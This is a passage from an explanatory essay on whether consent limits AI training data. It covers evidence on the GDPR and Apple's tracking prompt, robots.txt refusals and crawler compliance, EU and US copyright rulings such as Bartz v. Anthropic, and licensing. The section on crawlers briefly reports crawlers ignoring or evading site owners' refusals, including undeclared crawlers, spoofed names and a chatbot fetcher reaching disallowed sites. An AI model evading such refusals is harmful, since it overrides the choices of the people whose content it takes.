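*Too Much Data* gives some support to this. In the earlier example of two users with a correlation of 0.9, suppose each values her privacy at 1 and the platform offers each of them 0.30. If her neighbour sells, a user loses only 0.22 in privacy by selling, so she sells too, but if her neighbour refuses, she would lose 0.50, so she also refuses. At the same price, it is therefore stable for both to sell or for both to refuse. People who expect others to refuse have good reason to refuse themselves, and a union or patients' group could create that expectation.

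But the platform can break the strike cheaply. It offers one user 0.51, which she accepts whatever her neighbour does, and the neighbour then has reason to accept 0.23. The platform pays 0.74 in total for data worth about 1.25 to it. A strike therefore needs a way to stop members from selling separately, and must include nearly everyone who could supply substitute data.

Actors come closer to meeting these conditions than most people do. Pistilli and Trevelin describe agreements that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, after its members had voted almost unanimously to authorise a strike. The agreements let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how a company uses their voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin find it unclear how well this will protect them. Such deals suit generative models better than consent forms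 do, because a union can renegotiate when an unlisted use appears. But an actor's voice has commercial value because people recognise it. Members of a patients' forum have no union, and a developer can find conversational English elsewhere.

Viljoen makes the more radical argument that decisions about data affect whole populations, so democratic institutions should make them, with the power to permit useful collection as well as refuse harmful collection. This would give Ben a voice, which a strike by people like Adam would not. It would also let a majority approve the use of data from people who object.

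### What consent protects when it caps nothing

Another defence of consent accepts that it may not affect the size of a training set. Solove quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". People who enter a home uninvited wrong the owner even if they break nothing. Similarly, a developer that trains on the woman's account of her illness after she has refused wrongs her by treating her life as raw material, whether or not the model improves. Many legal theories of privacy rest on a related idea, which Viljoen summarises as the individual's ability to think for herself and be in charge of her own formation.

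On this view, consent to data collection is a bit like the right to refuse surgery, which might reduce the number of operations but does not exist for that purpose. Solove adds that respecting people's autonomy requires letting them make some choices even when they choose badly, and that some people do want to trade their data for discounts or free services.

However, the defence is only as good as the consent. Solove himself thinks that most consent in privacy law is fictional, and that fictional consent is dangerous because it makes a company's conduct look legitimate. He warns that opt-in could even embolden companies, since a ticked box looks like clearer permission than silence. Viljoen objects that these theories treat dignity as belonging to the person who supplies the data. The tattoo website therefore fully respected Adam's dignity without helping Ben.

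With generative models, the dignity argument supports a refusal better than it supports an agreement. If a developer honours the woman's refusal, the model cannot learn her story from her own posts and repeat it to a stranger, and that protects her even if every other member agrees. If she agrees, she loses control over what follows. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the "autonomy trap", because a person who freely agrees authorises systems that may later imitate her voice or writing, or use predictions about her to limit her options. Solove's proposal fits this imbalance because it would treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving a company only a weak, restricted licence that regulators could later declare invalid.

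### Rules that bind whatever people choose

Other rules do not depend on anyone's choice. Zuiderveen Borgesius separates laws that *empower* people, by requiring companies to ask them, from laws that *protect* people, by limiting what companies may do even with their agreement. Purpose limitation mostly protects. Solove would add duties to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them and to avoid unreasonable risk. Under such rules, it doesn't matter that users are tired of being asked or that refused data is easy to replace, because nobody has to refuse. If the law bars a hospital from passing on notes for chatbot training, the ban covers every patient's notes, including those of the 80% who never open letters.

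Barocas and Nissenbaum use medicine as an example of consent working. A patient who signs a consent form for a trial knows there are limits to what researchers may ask. An ethics board has already decided that the likely benefit justifies the risk, so her signature is only the last of several checks. They argue that consent and anonymity have been the only checks in online privacy, and that almost anything becomes permissible once a company has either.

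Purpose rules are also weak for general-purpose models. A rule against new purposes works best when the original purpose was narrow, such as treating a patient. But a company that collects data from the start "to develop and improve AI models" has stated a purpose that covers nearly everything a model might do. A regulator could demand a more precise purpose, yet the developer may not know what the model will be used for. Limits on risk work better under this uncertainty, because an inspector can test the finished model for leaked records or imitated voices without a list of its future uses. These limits would change how a developer trains and releases a model, though, more than how much data it collects.

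Purpose rules also differ in whether people can waive them. A rule they can't waive overrides those who would gladly share their records, which is the paternalism that worries Solove. People can waive the GDPR's rule by consenting to the new use. A company with a popular app can ask for that consent in a pop-up, and many users will click "accept" to get back to what they were doing.

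## When has a consent rule measurably reduced the data companies collect?

The best measurements come from two rules that started on a known date and covered some firms or devices but not others. The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps. Economists can compare the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group, a method called difference-in-differences. Most of these studies concern online advertising, where companies collect data for different reasons than AI developers do.

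### European firms stored less

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It uses seven years of records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers to compare about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones. The two groups' storage had moved together before the GDPR. Afterwards, the European firms stored about 12% less than the American ones in the first year and about 23% less in the second (reported in the study as logarithmic differences of 12.9% and 25.7%). The European firms may still have been adding data each year, but more slowly.

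European firms also cut their computing by 15.4%, which deleting old, unused files would not explain. The results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider, so firms probably did not just move their data elsewhere. Storage also fell among firms that did not use the provider's web services, so cookie banners cannot be the whole explanation.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data. The rise was 28% for software firms and smaller for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because firms spend much more on computing than on data.

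By these estimates, the GDPR left ordinary firms with less data and raised its cost. But consent was only part of the law. Firms also had to secure their data, keep records of how they used it and answer requests for deletion, and any of these duties could have discouraged storage. The study also leaves out multinationals, which include most of the leading AI developers, and the provider's records don't show what the stored data contained.

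### What cookie banners removed

Consent is easier to isolate in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022), which studies a company that predicts whether visitors to online travel agencies will buy something. The company identifies visitors through cookies, small files stored in their browsers, so it can't track anyone who refuses them. After the GDPR took effect, the number of cookies it recorded on European sites fell by about 12.5% compared with sites in countries the law didn't cover.

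The visitors who remained were 8% easier to track over time. Some privacy-conscious people had previously deleted their cookies or used private browsing, so they looked like new visitors each time. Once they could refuse tracking outright, they disappeared from the data. Advertisers gradually bid more for the remaining visitors, and the overall fall in revenue was not statistically significant. In Acemoglu's model, people who share their data reveal information about those who don't. Here, people who refused also made those who agreed more predictable.

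The company lost about an eighth of the people it could see, but its purchase-prediction model did not get worse by a statistically significant amount. This result is the closest to AI training because it concerns how a model performed with less data.

Websites also used fewer outside companies soon after the GDPR took effect. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French visitor. They counted each page's vendors, the outside companies it contacted for advertising, video, visitor statistics and similar services. One week after the law took effect, the count had fallen by 15%, and by 24% for advertising vendors. An earlier draft by Johnson and Shriver (2020) put the average at 14.5 vendors per site before and 12.4 after.

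By the end of 2018 the total number of vendors was back to its old level, although the number of advertising vendors was still 6% down. The law may have had more effect than this rebound suggests, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and might otherwise have added more. The study had no clean control group to test this. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that sites, including those with audiences outside the EU, cut their connections to outside providers.

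### What Apple's prompt removed

Apple gives each iPhone an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Before April 2021, apps could read it unless the user had switched this off in the settings. Since then, an app gets the identifier only if the user taps "Allow" on a standard prompt.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect of Apple's opt-in tracking prompt. They used data from a company that bids for advertising space in apps, covering about 30 billion advertising slots a day. In the United States, the share of iPhone traffic that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. On Android phones, which had no such prompt, it stayed at about 94%. Across 19 countries, the iPhone share fell by an average of 46 percentage points. The smallest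 fall was 24 points, in Indonesia.

Kraft and colleagues also broke the American figures down by step, comparing single days before and after the change:

| Step | 1 April 2021 | 31 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The user is an adult | 93% | 93% |
| The user has not refused in the phone's settings | 79% | 54% |
| The app shows the prompt | not needed | 93% |
| The user agrees | not needed | 36% |
| **Share of traffic that advertisers can track** | **74%** | **17%** |

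Each percentage applies to the users left after the step above, so multiplying the steps gives the last row. The share of adults who used the settings to refuse every app at once rose from 21% to 46%. Kraft and colleagues suggest that repeated prompts may have annoyed people into doing this. Fatigue may therefore lead iPhone users to refuse, even though it leads people to accept cookie banners.

Published opt-in rates for Apple's tracking prompt vary widely, partly because they measure different things. AdExchanger's *ATT Opt-In Rates* explains that some count all users and others only those who saw the prompt. Kraft's American data gives 17% for all users and 36% for those who saw it. Reported rates were between 11% and 15% soon after the launch, and one industry average reached 38% in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany*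 (2026). Opt-in seems to have risen, but not nearly to the old level of tracking.

The lost data was valuable. American advertisers paid 51% more to reach a trackable iPhone user, so Kraft and colleagues estimate that publishers lost about 21% of their advertising revenue from iPhone users. Aridor and Che (2024) found that online shops that had relied heavily on Facebook advertising received 26.2% fewer orders from new customers.

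### Why the prompt had a bigger effect

The GDPR's cookie rules and Apple's prompt both formally require opt-in consent. The most important difference is that Apple's software enforces the choice by withholding the identifier until the user agrees, whereas websites could use cookies before asking, and many did. Johnson and colleagues note that European regulators issued no fines in the web technology industry until the end of 2020, two and a half years after the GDPR took effect.

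The threat of a fine probably had some effect at first. Three-quarters of the initial drop in vendors happened within two days of the deadline. Sites with few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many, perhaps because fines depend on worldwide revenue and these sites had little European income to protect. Demirer and colleagues found that storage fell by 6.3 percentage points more in countries where firms considered regulators strict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

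Refusing was also easier on the iPhone. Apple's prompt puts the two answers side by side, while most cookie banners in 2018 offered "OK" and "More options". In an experiment that Kraft and colleagues describe, 55% of people agreed to cookies overall, but 77% did when the banner had no button for refusing immediately. In another, on a German shopping site, at most 42% of visitors responded to the banner. Under a properly enforced opt-in rule, everyone who ignored it would not have been tracked.

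Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took the preliminary view that Apple's tracking prompt steered users of other companies' apps towards refusing, while Apple's own requests steered them towards agreeing. Apple rejected this assessment, but in August 2026 it agreed to remove the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the German prompt and to make the two designs more similar. If many more Germans then agree to tracking, the original design was probably responsible for some of the refusals.

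The prompt had much less effect on data that a company could collect itself. Apple still gives each developer a separate identifier that works across that developer's own apps, so a company with several popular apps can follow people between them. Some developers also seem to have started collecting more. PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds* (2026) describes a study in which the economist Reinhold Kesler followed about 580,000 apps from 2021. Among those still available in 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data tied to an identified user had risen from 10.4% to 24.1%. Apps launched after the prompt were especially likely to collect names and email addresses.

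Kesler's figures come from labels that developers fill in themselves. Far more apps had labels in 2025 than in 2021, so some of the increase may be better reporting. But the pattern is plausible, because Apple's restriction of one identifier gave developers a reason to collect information that would let them recognise people in other ways. The restriction reduced tracking between companies and may have increased collection within each one.

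### Did the largest firms gain?

Critics argue that consent rules mainly help the largest companies. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration among vendors with an index that sums the squares of their market shares and rises when a few vendors dominate. The index rose by 17% in the week after the GDPR took effect, because websites kept Google and Facebook and dropped smaller vendors. Sites that asked visitors for consent showed no greater increase than the others, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused the increase.

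The effects of Apple's prompt also support the critics. Duch-Brown, Genakos and Lyu (2026), in *Is data privacy a losing game?*, studied the 5,000 leading mobile games in the United States and found that the prompt increased concentration and reduced the number of new games. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* reports that smaller firms bore most of the advertisers' losses. Apple's personalised advertising doesn't use the prompt, because it draws on data from Apple's own services.

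A rise in concentration doesn't mean large firms collect more data. Suppose one vendor serves 80 websites and four small ones serve 20 each. If the first falls to 76 and the others to 14 each, the concentration index rises by about 20%, although every vendor now receives data from fewer sites. The actual increase was also mostly temporary. Johnson and colleagues found that overall concentration had returned to its old level by the end of 2018, though in advertising it was still 6.3% higher.

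Even a company as large as Meta expected Apple's change to cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue in the following year. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023, updated June 2026) found that the number of apps recovered quickly after a temporary drop in new ones, and that new apps did better than established ones. This does not necessarily contradict the findings on games, since leading games are a small part of the App Store.

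The reply works better for the cookie rules than for Apple's prompt, and neither answer removes the advantage of companies that have their own users. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) argues that the GDPR encourages companies to keep data use in-house and favours those with direct relationships with consumers. Google and Meta deal directly with billions of consumers and also train AI models. A consent rule could therefore reduce the data available to a start-up while leaving its largest competitors with most of theirs.

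### How much carries over to AI training

Advertising depends on recognising particular people, and information about them goes out of date. A travel company wants to know who is looking for a flight this week, so last year's profile of a customer is of little use. If she refuses to be tracked today, the company immediately loses useful information, and Apple can cause the same loss whenever an app asks for her identifier.

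A developer that has copied a patients' forum can train many models on that copy. If a member refuses consent next year, her new posts may be left out, but the developer will still have the old ones. A consent rule therefore affects text already collected much less than it affects advertising data, unless it also requires developers to delete what they have. The advertising evidence is a better guide to data that companies need to keep collecting, such as chatbot conversations. But chatbot companies collect those from their own users, and Apple's prompt left that kind of collection mostly unaffected.

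Even a large reduction in training text could have only a modest effect on a model. If a rule reduced a developer's text by the same proportion as Apple's prompt reduced tracking in the United States, the developer would keep about a quarter of it. Under the original Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data would rise by about 48%, and the Chinchilla model's total loss would rise by about 4%. A 12.5% reduction, the same as for the travel company's cookies, would raise the data-dependent part by about 4%. These figures assume that every source shrinks equally and that the developer finds no replacements.

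Apple could impose its rule because apps could get the identifier only through its software. Nobody has that kind of control over text once it is on a public web page and other people have copied it.

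## Do website owners' and authors' refusals stop AI crawlers?

A crawler is a program that follows links from one web page to the next and saves a copy of each. Frontier developers run their own crawlers, and many also train on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has collected hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. By default, crawlers can copy any public page. An owner who objects can ask crawlers to stay away, forbid them in the site's legal terms, or try to block them.

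### Asking crawlers to stay away

Most owners who refuse use robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on their site. The format dates from 1994 and was mainly meant to stop crawlers from overloading servers. A crawler that follows the convention downloads the file first, looks for rules under its own name, and skips the pages they disallow. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, the operator of the patients' forum would add one line naming it and another reading "Disallow: /", where the slash stands for the whole site.

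A website owner has to name each crawler he wants to keep out in robots.txt, including Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. A single rule for all crawlers would be simpler, but it would also tell search engines to stay out unless he listed them as exceptions. Crawlers report their own names, so a program can give a false one. The engineers who wrote the internet standard for robots.txt warned that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes.

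A website operator can make finer distinctions in the terms of service, such as allowing search engines and archives but forbidding anyone to train a model or build a competing service. Few crawlers act on these terms, though, so the terms matter mainly if the operator later sues.

The European Union gives some refusals legal weight. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections), unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the reservation usually has to be in a form that software can read. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found that nearly all of them are lines in robots.txt. A protocol designed specifically for such reservations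 accounts for less than 2% of refusals in each of the five countries studied.

For nearly two years the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has been developing a way for website owners to state what others may do with their pages without listing crawlers by name. One draft, Illyes and Thomson's *AI Preference Attachment* (2026), would put the preference in robots.txt or in the technical header sent with each page. The working group has found it harder to define the uses. It has nearly agreed on "AI training" and "search" but still disagrees about what to call the use of a page to answer a chatbot's question, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026). The group's charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes enforcement and auditing.

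On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It treats AI training as if it were the name of a crawler, so a website owner can refuse every participating company with one ordinary robots.txt rule. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have announced support. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic has started to honour it, OpenAI plans to within months, Google plans to in 2027, and Meta has made no commitment.

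The new signal is still opt-out, so owners who do nothing will have expressed no preference. Even an owner's existing rule for all crawlers does not count as a training refusal (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using Common Crawl.

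### Blocking them

A barrier works differently, because the server doesn't send the page to the crawler. The site owner, or a company that handles the site's traffic, inspects each request and decides whether it comes from an unwanted crawler. Clues include the name the visitor gives, its network address, how fast it requests pages, and technical details of the connection. The server can then return an error, a puzzle that is hard for software, or a decoy page. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a great many websites, has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers.

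According to *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024), barriers protect better than robots.txt but have limits. The main limit is that the blocker must recognise the visitor. When the American magazine publisher People Inc. began blocking by default, the number of bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) also mentions Cloudflare's finding that the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around refusals.

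Neither method helps an author who doesn't run the website. The woman who posts on the patients' forum cannot edit its robots.txt, and if another member copies her post to a different site, the forum's refusal doesn't cover the copy. OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" for this reason in a paper for a workshop on crawler controls. Liu and Savage surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for such tools, but many artists did not know how to use them or had no control over the sites that showed their work. Authors can attach a refusal to the work itself, through a copyright notice or a watermark. But *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee and Hong, 2025) examined a training set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and found that the methods used to collect such data do not fully respect these marks.

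### How much of the web refuses

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) did the first large audit of refusals over time. They studied websites from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of training text drawn from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each collection, about 3,950 after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 random sites from those that appear in all three. They then used an archive of old web pages to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

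In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three collections came from sites whose robots.txt fully barred at least one AI organisation. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens.

These figures overstate what any single developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it barred even one organisation. In C4's largest sources, robots.txt files barred OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%. The refusals also came too late to affect the collections. C4, for example, consists of pages that Common Crawl saved in April 2019.

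Even deleting the refused text would have had little effect on a model's general ability. By the original Chinchilla formula, removing the 45% of C4 that terms of service restricted would raise the Chinchilla model's total loss by a little over 1%. A shortage of news and forum posts could have a larger effect than this estimate, since Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respected refusals to shift towards the websites of shops and organisations.

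Later studies count sites instead of tokens, so they do not extend this series directly. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully barred GPTBot in August and September 2025, and 9.1% barred ClaudeBot. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) examined the top 10,000 sites in November 2026. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt AnswerIndex could read, 16.8% barred GPTBot, but only 6.7% barred OpenAI's search crawler. Many owners evidently want to appear in AI search results without supplying training text.

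Ordinary websites refuse far less often. Lawenda collected the signals of 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026, and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. One template from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, accounts for 78% of the Czech refusals. Shoptet appears to have added a line refusing AI training to its customers' files in August or September 2026, as a default that shop owners can change. Without that template, the Czech rate would be 0.84%.

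The study is also a large natural test of the argument about defaults. Refusals appear on 60% to 95% of a company's customer sites when the company switches them on, but on at most 2.1% when owners have to do it themselves, as with Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt. However, these defaults protect the text of online shops, which developers probably value less than news or forum posts.

Low refusal rates do not mean that people approve of training without consent. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and industry professionals whether companies should be allowed to train on copyrighted work without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Even among the practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The sample was small, mostly European, and recruited through university mailing lists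 and social media, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the two groups is too large for sampling alone to explain. Few of those who object run a website, and robots.txt files record only website owners' choices.

### Which crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a busy website at their university. They changed the file every two weeks, first asking crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then allowing most of them into only one folder, and finally barring them from every page. They exempted eight search-related crawlers. Under the full ban, crawlers could still fetch robots.txt, so the researchers measured each crawler's compliance by the share of its requests that went to that file.

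| Crawler | Run by | Had the operator promised to obey? | Score under a full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI (training) | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic (training) | Yes | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI (pages that users ask about) | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |
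| HeadlessChrome | Anyone | Unknown | 1% |

The last row covers browsers that run without a screen, a common tool for scrapers who do not want to identify themselves. The team found signs that other programs were using well-known crawlers' names, which may explain some of the low scores. GPTBot fully obeyed the full ban, but under the partial ban about 70% of its requests went outside the permitted folder. The test covers one site for a few weeks, but its results fit an earlier study of seven AI crawlers, in which the six whose operators had promised to obey did so and Bytespider did not.

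Refusing also seems to work against Common Crawl. Lawenda drew a random sample of Slovak websites and compared those included in the archive's recent crawls with those missing. Sites that barred its crawler, CCBot, made up 2.75% of the missing sites and 0.35% of those included. This matters beyond a single crawler because many developers get their text from the archive.

A low share of requests for robots.txt is not evidence that crawlers disobey it. According to a statistic that circulated in November 2026, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' sites in 30 days, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. That is still 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per site per day, and a crawler needs to read the file only about once a day.

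Developers have become less willing to apply robots.txt to pages that a chatbot fetches while answering a question. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation now says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to these visits because a person starts them, while Anthropic makes no such exception. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ChatGPT-User was reaching sites that disallowed it, although it had a perfect compliance score in early 2025.

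Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced how pages reach chatbots by other routes. They built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented details, such as a person's home town, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated a detail shown to only one crawler, that crawler must have supplied it. Several chatbots repeated details shown only to search engines' crawlers. Once a search engine had stored a page, adding a robots.txt refusal or even taking the site offline did little to keep the page's content out of chatbots' answers.

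The experiment concerns live answers, and nobody outside the companies can run the same test on training data, where a single page leaves hardly any trace. Developers can also obtain training text indirectly, from an archive, a data seller or another company's scrape. The evidence therefore indicates that a refusal naming GPTBot or ClaudeBot stops those crawlers from taking new copies, but not that it keeps the site's text out of OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model.

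### When the law backs a refusal in Europe

A valid reservation in the EU removes the permission to mine a work, so a developer who copies it anyway needs a licence or another exception. Deciding what counts as valid is difficult because national laws differ. German law requires a machine-readable form, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law does not specify a form.

In the leading case, *Kneschke v LAION*, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, over a photograph on an image agency's website whose terms forbade automated collection. The regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 under an exception for scientific research. It remarked in passing that a refusal in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, presumably because software can now read ordinary language. Kneschke lost again on appeal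 in December 2025. The appeal judges said the form a refusal must take is disputed, and treated the machine-readability requirement as open to any technology. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

Appeal judges in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a dispute over a search engine. A court in Amsterdam found that a robots.txt file barring only certain AI crawlers did not reserve publishers' rights against a news monitoring service. An owner who refuses only GPTBot may therefore have reserved no rights against anyone else, which is one reason a single signal for all training would help. Lawenda notes that the courts have not settled whether a default such as Shoptet's counts as the rights holder's own decision.

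In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model involves copying in the legal sense, and whether the mining exception covers it. If the exception does not apply to training, developers would need permission even from owners who never refused. The case was still pending in October 2026.

Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have also committed to follow machine-readable refusals by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Owners can seldom check whether they comply, because the companies disclose little about what is in their datasets.

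### What American judges have decided

American copyright law has no equivalent of the EU reservation. It allows "fair use" without permission, and judges decide what is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. If training is fair use, an author's refusal has no effect under copyright law.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best-known test so far. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for using their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It kept the files in a central digital library and used selections from it for training.

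In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered these steps separately. He held that training on the bought books was fair use, because Anthropic used them to teach a model to produce new text, and the authors had not claimed that the model reproduced their books for users. Scanning was also fair use, he held, because Anthropic had replaced a paper copy it owned with a digital one and had not distributed the digital copy. But he held that downloading pirated copies and keeping them for a permanent library was not fair use, and that buying a book later did not excuse pirating it first.

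That left a trial over the pirated copies. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For roughly 500,000 works, damages could be anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered far fewer works than the number of files downloaded, partly because it left out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered their US copyright in time. It applied to past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for the future.

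The authors won because of where Anthropic got the books, and their lack of consent to training did not affect the result. Suppose the woman with the rare disease publishes a memoir and prints "no AI training" on the first page. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer could still buy one second-hand copy, scan it and train on it. Loakman and Lin call this a loophole. At an assumed $20 a book, buying the 500,000 works would have cost Anthropic $10 million, 1/150 of the settlement. The case gives developers a strong reason to pay for their copies, although whether it deters them from using unpaid ones depends on how likely they are to be caught.

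Other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Earlier in 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence of Ross, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross's system did not generate text, which limits the comparison with models that do. All three decisions came from trial courts, which do not bind one another.

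OpenAI published an article titled *Fair use benefits everyone* on the same day it announced its support for the shared refusal signal. It describes that support as voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. The two positions are consistent, since a company can honour refusals as a courtesy while maintaining that the law does not require it to.

### Who gets paid

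Publishers increasingly refuse AI crawlers in order to start a negotiation. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, began disallowing every bot that it had not approved. Its list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, says the company will sue AI companies that it cannot persuade to pay. *The Atlantic* admits only bots whose operators have a licence or that bring it many readers. So far, only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers disallow all bots by default.

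Most of the licensing money goes to owners of large archives. Google pays Reddit for posts that its users wrote for free, and few of the large deals pay the original creators. HarperCollins is an exception, because it asked each author for permission and offered half of the $5,000 that a developer paid per title. Small forums have little chance of any deal. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that robots.txt has no way to state a price, and proposes a protocol that would let any site set one. Lawyers' fees for a contract with each developer would probably exceed what a small forum's posts are worth, so an automatic price might be the only way for small sites to sell, though developers would still have to choose to pay it.

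For the richest developers, a licence is mostly an added cost they can easily afford, and it gives them newspaper text that their rivals must license separately or do without. Developers who obey refusals and don't pay have to collect text elsewhere, and that text is probably worse. A 2026 study that Lawenda cites found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

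In the United States, *Bartz* may also lead developers to buy books instead of licensing them. A developer who can lawfully train on a $20 copy has little reason to pay $5,000 for permission, unless the licence offers something extra, such as clean digital files, protection from lawsuits or the right to quote long passages. Licensing still has an advantage for news, because articles appear daily and publishers can restrict access to them. Some news licences also cover the live retrieval of articles for chatbot answers, so their price is not a measure of how much the developer values the archive as training data.

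## Can data protection law stop companies training on their own users' data?

A crawler has to fetch a page before a developer can train on it, so the website's owner gets at least one chance to refuse. Companies don't need to crawl for their own users' data. Meta already stores the posts on Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI stores what people type into ChatGPT. The main legal obstacle to training on this material is the law on how companies may use personal data they already hold.

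In the EU, that law is the GDPR. The fullest official interpretation of how it applies to AI training is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Ireland's regulator requested the opinion in September 2024, when the national regulators had no common position. The Irish regulator's view matters more than most because Meta, Google and OpenAI run their European businesses from Dublin.

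### The steps between a post and a training run

Suppose the woman with the rare disease has commented for years on a public Facebook page for patients and has asked a chatbot about her symptoms. Facebook's owner and the chatbot's developer would both like to train on what she wrote.

A company first needs a lawful ground for training on its users' data. Consent would have to be opt-in, and most users would never respond to the request. The company could hardly argue that its contract with a user requires training, because the chatbot can answer her question without learning from it. That leaves legitimate interest, which the company has to justify in three steps.

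A company must first name a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. This is easy, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to help users as an example.

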